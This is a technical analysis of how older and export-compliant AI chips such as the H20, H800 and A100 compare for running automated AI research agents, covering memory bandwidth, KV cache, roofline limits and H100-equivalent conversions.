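# How much older and export-compliant AI chips count toward running automated AI researchers

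## The chips in question and what an AI researcher needs from them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that run large language models, and since October 2022 US export rules have limited which of them it may sell to China. Companies in China and elsewhere nonetheless hold large stocks of chips that are several years old, that Nvidia slowed down in some respect to satisfy the rules, or that are one generation behind the newest. An owner could use such a stock to run automated AI researchers, which are AI agents that do AI research a human would otherwise do. How many copies (running instances) a stock can support, and how well they run, depends on which property of the chip sets the limit.

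The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is hard to compare with the H100, an unrestricted chip of the same generation. Its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 296 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) against the H100's 1,979, so on arithmetic alone it takes almost seven H20s to replace one H100. But the H20 reads its own memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) against 3.35, and holds more, 96 gigabytes (GB) against 80, so it may be the better chip for producing text. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) estimates that the H20 is more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. That estimate predates the H20's mass production and is close to its 19% lead in memory bandwidth.

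### Nine accelerators compared

The table gives speeds in TFLOP/s, bandwidth in TB/s and the speed of chip-to-chip links in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The figures in italicized rows come from resellers, analysts and widely repeated reports rather than a manufacturer's datasheet, and a dash marks a figure without a firm source.

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Memory | Bandwidth | Links | Power |
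|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 624 (integer) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.04 | 600 | 400 W |
| *A800* | *2022* | *624 (integer)* | *312* | *80 GB* | *2.04* | *400* | *400 W* |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 900 | 700 W |
| *H800* | *2023* | *1,979* | *989* | *80 GB* | *3.35* | *400* | *700 W* |
| *H20* | *2024* | *296* | *148* | *96 GB* | *4.0* | *900* | *400 W* |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 | 900 | 700 W |
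| RTX Pro 5500 | 2026 | – | – | 84 GB | 1.40 | 128 | 600 W |
| *Huawei Ascend 910C* | *2025* | *about 1,500 (integer)* | *about 750* | *128 GB* | *3.2* | – | – |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 278 GB | 8.0 | 1,800 | 1,400 W |

Two conventions cause most of the confusion in published figures. The first is sparsity, a scheme in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. Nvidia's H100 page lists 3,958 TFLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, while *Chip Specifications*, a listing by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the speed without it, 1,979. That number is easy to misread because Nvidia's 16-bit figure with sparsity is also 1,979. The second convention is how link speed is counted. Nvidia counts traffic in both directions and lists 900 GB/s for the H100, while SemiAnalysis counts one direction and lists 450. The table gives speeds without sparsity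 and counts link traffic in both directions. The A100 row comes from Nvidia's datasheet, which lists speeds with and without sparsity, and the GB300 row comes from SemiAnalysis, with the link speed doubled to match.

The H20 figures are less well sourced. In the forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, user 12150073 asked Nvidia for an official datasheet and was told to contact the sales team. The user had found only unofficial pages, including *NVIDIA HGX H20* from the reseller Viperatech, which lists 296 TFLOP/s, 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s. The page also lists 74 TFLOP/s for a 32-bit format that runs at half the 16-bit speed on chips of this generation, so the table gives 148 for 16-bit. By the listed figures, the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power. Policy analysts give similar ratios. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations,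 puts it at over six times, and the think tank IFP, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), puts it at almost six.

Some figures in the Huawei row are calculated from the H200's. According to IFP, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, which puts the Huawei chip near 750 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, with 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

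Four of the nine chips are export-compliant, meaning that they fell under the limits in force when they were launched:

- The A800 replaced the A100 in China after the rules of October 2022, which covered any chip as capable as the A100 or better. Nvidia cut the links from 600 to 400 GB/s and left arithmetic and memory alone.
- The H800 stood in for the H100 in the same way, with links of 400 GB/s where the original has 900.
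- The H20 followed in late 2023, when Washington tightened the rules and closed off the two earlier variants. The new limits applied to peak arithmetic and to arithmetic per unit of chip area, so Nvidia removed about 85% of the H100's arithmetic speed and kept the fast memory.
- The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card from September 2026, built for a regime that restricts memory bandwidth as well. It has the same chip configuration as the RTX 5090, a gaming card, with 84 GB of memory in place of 32 and 22% less bandwidth.

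The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, while the other chips are data-centre accelerators. It uses GDDR7, the memory of graphics cards, instead of the high-bandwidth memory that is stacked beside the processor in an accelerator. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, reports a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, about a third of the H20's. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* attributes the drop in bandwidth from the gaming card to a narrower and slower memory interface. The card connects through PCIe 5.0, the standard slot on a computer's main board, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). That slot carries a seventh as much data as the H100's dedicated links. The card seems an odd choice for a data centre, but Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion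 on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that it fully complies with the US limits.

The H100 and H200 are full-strength chips. They have the same processor die, but the H100 has five stacks of memory around it and the H200 has six newer ones. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the GB300's Blackwell generation. In December 2025, IFP found that Hopper chips were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters.

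### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers fixed by training, and they must be in the chip's memory before the model can run. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 140 GB for the weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each. That is too much for an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. The operator can spread the model over several chips or store each weight in 8 bits, which reduces the total to 70 GB, just small enough for one H100.

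Work on a request begins with prefill, the phase in which the model reads its input. Because all the input tokens are known in advance, the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches many times, so prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A rule of thumb is two operations per weight per token, or 140 billion operations per token for the 70-billion-weight model. At peak 8-bit speed, an input of 10,000 tokens therefore takes at least 0.7 seconds on an H100 and at least 4.7 seconds on an H20. Real systems run below their peak, but the ratio between these times shows how much the H20's reduced arithmetic speed slows prefill.

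Decode, the phase in which the model writes, produces one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every token the chip must read all the weights from memory again, and with a single session it uses each weight once per read. Reading 70 GB takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic takes the H100 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 just under half a millisecond. The H20 finishes first even though it has only one-seventh of the H100's arithmetic units, because on both chips those units spend nearly the whole step waiting for memory. Storing the weights in 4 bits would halve the reading time again. Hopper chips have no 4-bit arithmetic, but IFP points out that they can store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, so an older chip still gets much of the benefit.

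The weights are not the only thing the chip reads. For every token already in the session, the model stores intermediate results that it consults when it writes the next one. This record is the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result in it). Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, at 16 bits per number, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

where the heads are parallel units, each of which compares the current token with earlier ones. The first 2 stands for keys and values, the last for the two bytes of a 16-bit number. For Llama 3 70B this comes to about a third of a megabyte per token: 1.3 GB for a session of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. The second figure is more than half an H100's memory, for one session.

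Model designers have shrunk the cache. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, kept separate keys and values for every head, so its cache would need 618 GB at 128,000 tokens, compared with 350 GB for its weights. Llama 3 shares each set of keys and values among a group of heads. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses keys and values into a smaller joint record, which Patel and Singh credit with making the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design. The number of long sessions a chip can hold therefore depends heavily on the model.

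Operators usually batch sessions, so that a group of chips advances many at once and reads the weights only once per step for the whole batch. Total output rises steeply with batch size at first, because the extra arithmetic fits into time the chip would otherwise spend waiting for memory. At some batch size the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. This crossover follows from the chip's ridge point (its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth) and comes at a much smaller batch size on an H20 than on an H100. Batching doesn't reduce the reading of caches, because each session has its own and the chip must read all of them at every step. Patel and Singh note that this part of the work therefore depends on memory bandwidth at any batch size.

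Memory capacity also limits the batch. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB. Once it holds the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B's weights, it has room for 11 sessions of 128,000 tokens, ignoring working space. Eight H20s have room for 14, and eight H200s have room for 23. The H200s fit about twice as many sessions as the H100s with only 76% more memory, because the weights take up the same 140 GB on both servers. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* also places the H200's advantage in long contexts and large caches, where the H100 runs out of memory first.

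Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. This reduces arithmetic in both phases, and at small batch sizes it also reduces how many weights the chip reads from memory. All the weights must still fit in memory, because the next token may use any expert. At 16 bits, Mixtral's weights take up 93.4 GB, which is too much for one H100 and just within the 96 GB of an H20. In a large batch, different sessions use different experts, so the chip reads most of the weights anyway. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need less arithmetic relative to memory, which suits a chip like the H20.

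When a model spans several chips, the links between them matter because the chips must exchange partial results at every layer. A mixture-of-experts model adds more traffic because it sends tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. A Hopper server connects eight chips over fast links, and a GB300 rack connects 72. The A800 and H800 have slower links than the A100 and H100, so they perform as well on a model that fits on one chip but fall behind as the model is spread over more chips.

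### The research workload

An automated AI researcher needs more from its chips than a chatbot does. To find out whether a change to a training method helps, it might read the code and earlier results, write the change, start a test run, wait, read the log, find an error and try again. Each round adds to the session, which can grow to a hundred thousand tokens or more. Nvidia says on its blog that coding agents need quick responses across many steps and long context to reason over a whole codebase. A research agent does similar work and also runs experiments.

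How long rereading takes depends on whether the KV cache from the last round is still in memory. If it is, the chip needs to prefill only the new tokens. With the 70-billion-weight model, an H20 takes about a second to prefill 2,000 new tokens of log. If the operator has discarded the cache to make room, the chip must process the whole session again. For 100,000 tokens, that takes at least 7 seconds on an H100 and 47 on an H20, before the extra time needed to compare each token with all earlier ones. An H20 is therefore a good chip for long agent sessions only when their caches stay in memory.

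While an agent waits for a tool call to finish, such as a test run, it writes nothing, but its cache still occupies the chip's memory, which another copy could use. The operator can leave the cache in place, move it to the server's slower main memory and back, or drop it and repeat the prefill later. The most efficient option depends on how long the tool takes, which in AI research ranges from seconds for a file search to days for a training run.

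Running many copies in one batch increases total output, because the chips read the model's weights once per step for the whole batch. It also slows each copy, because every step must wait for the chips to do the arithmetic and read the caches for all the copies. Slow copies are acceptable for trying a thousand independent ideas, but a few fast copies are worth more when each experiment depends on the last. The number of copies alone doesn't reflect this difference.

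A model's size determines the minimum hardware needed to run it. SemiAnalysis reports from its benchmark of agent workloads that Hopper chips struggle to serve Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at all. A stock of chips that could run thousands of copies of a modest model may run few copies of the best one available, and using the better model probably matters a great deal for research.

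To run experiments that involve training a model, even a small one, an agent needs chips beyond those it runs on. IFP notes that training usually depends on arithmetic speed, while inference (running a finished model) usually depends on memory bandwidth. The H20 is weakest at training, so a laboratory with only H20s could host many agents but would have little computing power for their experiments. The Ascend 910C has more arithmetic speed, but IFP describes its software as prone to malfunction, especially in larger clusters. An A100 has twice the H20's 16-bit speed, and a laboratory that owns both might sensibly run its agents on the H20s and their experiments on the A100s.

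### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts who want one number for a mixed stock convert it into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's score on some property by the H100's, multiply by the number of chips and add up the results. The usual property is 8-bit arithmetic speed, and "H100-equivalent" without further comment means that. Nothing in the method requires it. The same division works for bandwidth or capacity, with these results for 1,000 chips of each type:

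| 1,000 chips | By 8-bit arithmetic | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 or A800 | 320 | 610 | 1,000 |
| H800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| H20 | 150 | 1,190 | 1,200 |
| H200 | 1,000 | 1,430 | 1,760 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | – | 420 | 1,050 |
| Ascend 910C | 760 | 960 | 1,600 |
| GB300 | 2,530 | 2,390 | 3,480 |

The H20's value differs eightfold between the first column and the last. The ranking also depends on the measure, since an A100 is worth about two H20s by arithmetic speed but only about half an H20 by memory bandwidth. The H800 counts as a full H100 in every column because Nvidia cut only its link speed, which the table leaves out. By link speed, 1,000 H800s equal 440 H100s.

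The number format also matters. The 8-bit speeds of the A100 and the Ascend 910C are for integers, while the H100's is for floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of sizes. According to Patel and Singh, in models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few intermediate values are often about a hundred times larger than the rest, and simple rounding to 8-bit integers then sharply degrades the output. Software can work around this, so the integer speed is usable, but it takes extra care that is mostly unnecessary on the H100.

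At the other end of the range, the GB300 calculates three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8. IFP measures computing power in units of a sister chip, the B300, running at 8-bit speed, and triples each B300's weight if developers learn to exploit the 4-bit format. Assuming no exports to China and no smuggling, IFP estimates that American computing power from chips made in 2026 would be 21 times China's at 8-bit speed and 49 times with the 4-bit format, for the same number of chips.

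All these conversions are based on specifications, but a chip can perform worse than its specifications suggest. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek found the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs would be equivalent to 600 H100s, fewer than in any column of the table.

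## What chip specifications predict

A chip's specifications are enough to work out the least time a model could take on it. The standard method is the roofline model. For each step of work, it compares the time the chip needs for the arithmetic with the time it needs to read the data, and takes the longer of the two, because a chip can do both at once. Patel and Singh give it as a formula:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

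Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the work requires for each byte the chip reads. A chip's ridge point is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of work whose intensity is below the ridge point, and arithmetic speed limits work above it.

The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations and read 4.0 trillion bytes from memory each second, so its ridge point is 74 operations per byte (296 ÷ 4.0). The ridge point of the H100 and H800 is about 590 (1,979 ÷ 3.35). The A100's is 153 in 16-bit arithmetic (312 ÷ 2.04) and 306 with 8-bit integers.

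| Chip | Ridge point at 8 bits | Ridge point at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 306 (integer) | 153 |
| H100, H800 | 591 | 295 |
| H20 | 74 | 37 |
| H200 | 412 | 206 |
| Ascend 910C | about 470 (integer) | about 235 |
| GB300 | 625 | 313 |

*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) lists the same 16-bit values for the A100 and the H200.

A chip with a higher ridge point can be slower on some work. At 50 operations per byte, an H20 runs at 200 TFLOP/s and an H100 at 168, because memory speed limits both chips and the H20's memory is faster. The H100 overtakes the H20 at 88 operations per byte. Above 590, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, which is the full ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds.

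### Operations per byte in a language model

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives the intensity of decode for a single layer. For a layer with N × K weights and a batch of M sessions, one step takes 2 × M × N × K operations. With 16-bit weights the chip reads 2 × N × K bytes, so the intensity is M operations per byte, or 20 for a batch of 20 sessions. With 8-bit weights the chip reads half as many bytes, so the intensity is 2M.

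A dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 8-bit weights therefore reaches the ridge point at 37 sessions on an H20 and at about 295 on an H100. On an A100, it reaches it at 153 sessions if the chip calculates with 8-bit integers, or at about 76 if the chip stores the weights in 8 bits and calculates in 16.

Batch size determines which chip runs the previous section's 70-billion-weight model faster. If the sessions are so short that their caches hardly matter, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds (ms) per step for any batch up to 37 sessions, and an H100 needs 20.9 ms for any batch up to 295. The H20 is faster until the batch reaches 44 sessions, when its arithmetic also takes 20.9 ms. At 295 sessions it needs 140 ms per step, while the H100 still needs 20.9 ms. An H20 is therefore worth 1.19 H100s at batches of up to 37 sessions and 0.15 at 295.

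Mixture-of-experts models reach the crossover at much larger batches. As *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) points out, their effective batch is the number of sessions that reach each expert. DeepSeek's large models send each token to 8 of 256 experts, so a batch of 64 gives each expert two tokens on average, or 4 operations per byte with 8-bit weights. To reach the ridge point, the expert layers would need a batch of about 1,200 sessions on an H20 and about 9,500 on an H100.

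The intensity of attention, the part of the model that reads the KV cache, is the same at any batch size because every session has its own cache. It depends instead on how many heads share each set of keys and values. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives it as 2g ÷ p, where g is the number of heads in a group and p is the number of bytes per number. With eight heads per group and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, the intensity is 8 operations per byte, far below every ridge point in the table.

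DeepSeek's compressed cache is the exception, because all 128 heads read the same small record. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, put its intensity at about 242 operations per byte in 16-bit arithmetic. That is just under the H800's ridge point of 295, but almost eight times the H20-3e's ridge point of 31. The H20-3e is a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. When they timed the attention step alone on single chips, the H800 processed 261,000 tokens per second and the H20-3e processed 47,000. With an equivalent form of attention that reads more cache and does less arithmetic, the H20-3e processed 101,000 tokens per second and the H800 processed 75,000.

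### A 671-billion-weight model on sixteen H20s

A whole system has more limits than one chip. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, works them out for a cluster in production use, two servers with eight H20s each. The model has the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion weights stored in 8 bits, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Its cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token. Liu calculates the time for one decode step with 64 sessions of 8,192 tokens (8K) each, under two ways of dividing the model:

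- The tensor layout splits every weight matrix across all 16 chips, so each chip holds 42 GB of weights. Operators normally divide a cache by giving each chip some of the heads, but all heads share DeepSeek's compressed record. Each chip therefore stores and reads the whole cache of every session.
- The expert layout places different experts on different chips and gives every chip its own copy of the remaining weights, about 18 GB. Each chip then reads 59 GB of weights per step. In return, each session's cache sits on one chip only.

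Weight traffic depends on how many experts the batch uses, since a chip reads an expert once per step however many sessions need it. If each token uses k of E experts and the router spreads b sessions evenly, then

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^b

With k = 8, E = 256 and b = 64, the share is 87%, so the weight traffic is all the non-expert weights plus 87% of the expert weights. Liu's main results use a more cautious rule that counts every expert when there are 32 or more sessions, which overstates weight traffic by about 13% at this batch size.

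For the cache, let S be the number of tokens in a session, c the bytes per token and s the number of chips that share the cache between them:

cache traffic per chip = b × S × c ÷ s

In the tensor layout s is 1, and each chip reads 64 × 8,192 × 70 kilobytes, or 36.8 GB, at every step. In the expert layout s is 16 and each chip reads 2.3 GB. The same quantities give the limit on memory capacity:

largest batch = (memory − weights − overhead) × s ÷ (S × c)

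One session of 8,192 tokens needs 0.58 GB. Liu gets a limit of about 70 sessions for the tensor layout and about 644 for the expert layout, which implies that roughly 14 GB of each chip's 96 GB goes to overhead. These are the results, with times in milliseconds per step:

| Layout | Reading weights | Reading caches | Arithmetic | Network | Whole step | Most sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
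| Tensor | 10.5 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 19.7–31.6 | 70 |
| Tensor, sparse attention | 10.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 12.8–23.2 | 70 |
| Expert | 14.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 15.3–28.9 | 644 |

The lower estimate of step time assumes that memory access, arithmetic and network communication all happen at once, so the slowest determines the total, while the higher estimate assumes that they happen one after another. Each session gets one token per step, or between 32 and 51 tokens per second in the tensor layout.

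Memory capacity is the first limit in the tensor layout. At 64 sessions, arithmetic takes 3.0 ms and reading memory takes 19.7 ms. Adding sessions widens the gap, because each one adds about three times as much reading time as arithmetic time. At 70 sessions the memory is full, and the arithmetic units are still idle for more than four-fifths of the step. Sparse attention, a feature of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reads only selected parts of the cache, shortens the step but doesn't raise the limit, because later steps may read any part of the cache and all of it must stay in memory.

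In this layout, faster arithmetic would not help the operator. Sixteen H100s would need 23.5 ms for the same reading, and they have less memory. If the overhead is again 14 GB per chip, 16 H100s could hold about 42 sessions in the tensor layout and about 200 in the expert layout by the capacity formula, less than a third of what the H20s hold. The weights and overhead take up so much of an 80 GB chip that the H20's extra 16 GB more than triples the space left for caches. The A100 also has 80 GB, so the same limits apply to it.

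The number of sessions that fit is also inversely proportional to session length. At 100,000 tokens per session, a plausible length for a research agent, 16 H20s can hold 5 sessions in the tensor layout and 52 in the expert layout.

All the times in the table are computed lower bounds. Liu took the network's speed from tests on the cluster and the chips' speeds from their specifications. In tests, the chips reached 81% of their rated bandwidth and 89% of their rated 8-bit speed, and using these measured values makes the bounds 15–24% longer. Liu had not yet compared the predicted step times with measured ones, but planned to for at least 12 combinations of layout, batch size and session length. The analysis can already rule out some plans, since no software will fit 100 such sessions into memory that holds 70. Without measured step times, it can't show how close a working server comes to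 the bounds.

### Where the missing arithmetic shows

Liu concludes that the H20's arithmetic limit is out of reach, because memory fills up first. That is true of the tensor layout. The expert layout has room for nine times as many sessions, and Liu doesn't test the arithmetic limit there. Scaling the rows of the table gives an answer, which is a calculation from Liu's figures and not one of Liu's results. The time for reading weights stays at 14.7 ms, since it already includes every expert. Cache reading and arithmetic grow in proportion to the batch size b, so they meet when

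14.70 + 0.58 × b/64 = 2.99 × b/64

which gives b ≈ 390. Beyond roughly 390 sessions, arithmetic takes longer than memory traffic. At the full 644 sessions it takes 30 ms against 20.5, and on H100s it would take 4.5. The H20's reduced arithmetic is therefore not always hidden behind its memory.

In the expert layout, the network adds a fixed delay of 7.0 ms per step, plus 3.7 ms for every 64 sessions. Scaled the same way, network time exceeds memory time at about 160 sessions and reaches 44 ms at 644, longer than the arithmetic takes. On this cluster, slow links between the servers would therefore be the main limit at large batches, and the arithmetic would add time only where the chips fail to overlap it with communication. A cluster with faster links would be limited by the arithmetic instead.

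The number format could also make arithmetic the limit at fewer sessions. Liu assumes that all arithmetic runs at the 8-bit speed. But according to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, DeepSeek's official software calculates attention in 16 bits, which the H20 processes at half the speed. Attention accounts for about two-thirds of the operations here. At half speed for that share, arithmetic becomes a tighter limit than memory at about 215 sessions and a tighter limit than the network at about 350.

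The larger batch still increases total output. By the same scaling, the 16 H20s produce 2,100 to 3,400 tokens per second with 70 sessions in the tensor layout and 6,800 to 14,600 with 644 sessions in the expert layout, though each of the 644 sessions gets only 11 to 23 tokens per second.

How much the missing arithmetic costs depends on the model as well as the batch. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* compares chips for the case in which batches are so large that reading the weights costs almost nothing. It puts the attention layers and the other layers on separate groups of chips, assumes that every chip runs at its peak, and leaves out communication. The results are costs per million output tokens at cloud rental prices ($2 an hour for an H800, $0.80 for an H20 and $0.75 for an A800). Dividing the costs by those prices gives chip time, and from that follows the number of H800s that 1,000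 chips of each type replace. These are also H100-equivalents, since the H800 and the H100 differ only in their links:

| 1,000 chips | DeepSeek-V3, 8K | DeepSeek-V3, 32K | Qwen3 235B, 8K | Qwen3 235B, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 170 | 170 | 760 | 1,040 |
| A800 | 170 | 180 | 490 | 560 |
| Ascend 910B | 160 | 160 | 400 | 450 |

The Ascend 910B is the predecessor of Huawei's 910C, and StepFun used the weakest version. Qwen3 235B is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its attention heads share keys and values in groups. With 8-bit caches, its attention does 32 operations per byte, compared with 512 for DeepSeek-V3. An H20 can therefore read Qwen's caches at full speed, but its arithmetic speed limits it on DeepSeek's. Longer sessions raise the H20's value for Qwen because the work they add is mostly cache reading.

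At Liu's batch of 64, however, memory traffic dominates even for the DeepSeek model, and 1,000 H20s are worth 1,190 H100s if the network isn't the limit. So for models of the same design, the H20's value relative to the H100 falls by a factor of seven between a modest batch and a very large one, and no single conversion rate can be right for both.

In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate an intensity of about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3 with 32 sessions. They call these values relatively small and conclude that memory bandwidth will limit such systems. Both values are well below their baseline chip's ridge point of about 560, but 90 is already past the ridge point of an H20, so compute would limit DeepSeek-V3 on that chip.

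### One session at a time

An operator who wants one copy to run as fast as possible gives it the whole cluster. With a batch of one, each layer must wait for the one before it, so few steps can overlap and Liu adds up their times. In the tensor layout, reading the few experts that the token needs takes only 0.6 ms, but the chips must combine their results 122 times per token, and the delay of 33 microseconds per exchange adds 4.0 ms. The total is at least 4.9 ms per token, which limits the session to about 205 tokens per second. In the expert layout, the chip that holds the session must read 19.3 GB by itself, and 116 exchanges of 60 microseconds add 7.0 ms, which limits the session to about 85 tokens per second.

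The tensor layout holds far fewer sessions but runs a single session 2.4 times as fast. Liu suggests that this tradeoff explains why companies with the same hardware have chosen opposite layouts.

The time behind these figures is mostly delay that Liu measured on one cluster and attributes to software, though Liu calls the figures physical bounds. The delay is about the same inside a server as between servers, so the wires can't be the cause. Liu reports that well-tuned production systems reduce it to around 10 microseconds. At that delay, the ceiling for the tensor layout would be above 400 tokens per second.

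Actual speeds can also fall well short of the limit set by a chip's specifications. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, each generating text for a single session. The H100 reached 19–31% of the speed that its memory bandwidth allows and the A100 19–42%, while the L4, a small chip with a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, mostly reached well over half. Part of the shortfall comes from the time the server's main processor takes to launch the many small programs in each step, which matters more when the chip finishes them quickly. Recording the launches once and replaying them made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster.

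Gaps like these also make the ratio between two chips' specifications an unreliable guide to their relative performance. The H100 has 64% more bandwidth than the A100, but it was only about 43% faster in one of Chen's tests, which used the model Qwen-2.5-7B and 2,048 tokens of context. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a case with 32 sessions and 32-bit arithmetic in which the cheaper L40S even outperformed an H100 with more than twice its bandwidth, because the matrices were too small to use the H100 fully.

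### Reading a prompt

Prefill is limited by compute. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, Liu puts the intensity at around 1,000 operations per byte, above the ridge points of both the H20 and the H100. Processing the prompt takes 2 × 37 billion × 8,192 operations, or 606 trillion. At half their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for prefill, 16 H20s need at least 256 ms and 16 H100s about 38 ms. Attention adds as much as 25 ms on the H20s at this length, and this time grows with the square of the prompt length.

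In the tensor layout, the 256 ms spent reading the prompt would be enough for 13 decode steps, in which 64 sessions could have written about 830 tokens. Reading ten tokens therefore takes an H20 cluster about as much time as writing one. On sixteen H100s, reading the same prompt would take less time than two decode steps. Agents read far more than they write, so a cluster of H20s could spend much of its time on prefill unless it keeps caches in memory or leaves prefill to other chips. StepFun's cost comparison relies on leaving prefill to other chips, and an owner with some H800s or A100s could do the same.

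### Speed against cost

An operator who owns more chips than one copy of the model needs can spread each copy over more of them to make it faster. Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, models how far this goes. In a simple version for dense models and short sessions, the time per token is

exchange delays + max(weight bytes ÷ (chips × bandwidth), operations ÷ (chips × arithmetic speed))

Adding chips shortens the second term but lengthens the delays, because more chips have to exchange results at each layer. Beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. Erdil shows that the shortest possible time per token falls only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth cuts that time by about 20%.

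This favours older chips, at least for speed. With Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, Erdil's full model, which also covers caches, network bandwidth and mixture-of-experts models, gives these maximum speeds for one session:

| Chip | Tokens per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 152 | 24 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 |
| V100 (2017) | 105 | 102 |

An A100 cluster can thus run a copy at 87% of the speed of an H100 cluster, with a third more chips. The V100, two generations behind the H100, reaches more than two-thirds of its speed but needs four times as many chips. By Erdil's rule of thumb, each new generation gives about 25% more speed at the same cost per token and halves the number of chips needed. Using older chips therefore reduces the number of copies an owner can run more than it reduces the speed of each copy.

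Running a model at top speed is expensive. On H100s at $2 an hour, Erdil's preferred setup for the same model serves 109 sessions on 7 chips, or about 16 per chip, at 99 tokens per second each. That is two-thirds of the maximum speed, and it costs $0.37 per million tokens. Storing the weights in 4 bits raises the speed to 122 tokens per second and lowers the cost to $0.23. To match the speeds that commercial providers offered in 2024, Erdil has to assume that the value of a token to customers rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrives.

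The full model assumes that chips sustain only 70% of their peak arithmetic speed and 75% of their bandwidth. It still couldn't reproduce the speed of the fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B until Erdil added speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Speculative decoding roughly halves the time per token but does more arithmetic for each byte read, so an H20 has less spare arithmetic capacity for it than an H100 when batches are large.

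Memory bandwidth matters much more in long sessions. In a session of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, reads 36 GB of cache for every token it writes. Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens written on H100s, which is about 3.0 hours of one chip's time. An H20 would need 2.5 hours, which comes to $2.00 at StepFun's rental price.

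Erdil finds that DeepSeek's models, by contrast, are often limited mainly by the arithmetic of attention, even on H100s and at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. An H20 has a seventh of the arithmetic speed, so it reaches that limit at even shorter contexts. The owner of a large stock of H20s would do better with a model that groups its attention heads, or could convert a DeepSeek model to the form that Meng and Pan tested. Their converted DeepSeek-V3.1 kept its average score of 77.8% on eight standard tests. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 3.2 to 6.1, so conversion without further training probably reduces quality somewhat.

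## What has been measured on A100, H800 and H20 systems

The largest published measurement on an export-compliant chip comes from DeepSeek's own public service. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, an overview of software the company has released, reports that a server with eight H800s averaged 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's fuller account, reports that the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, using an average of 227 servers and a peak of 278. Sessions received 20 to 22 tokens per second and had an average of 4,989 tokens in their caches.

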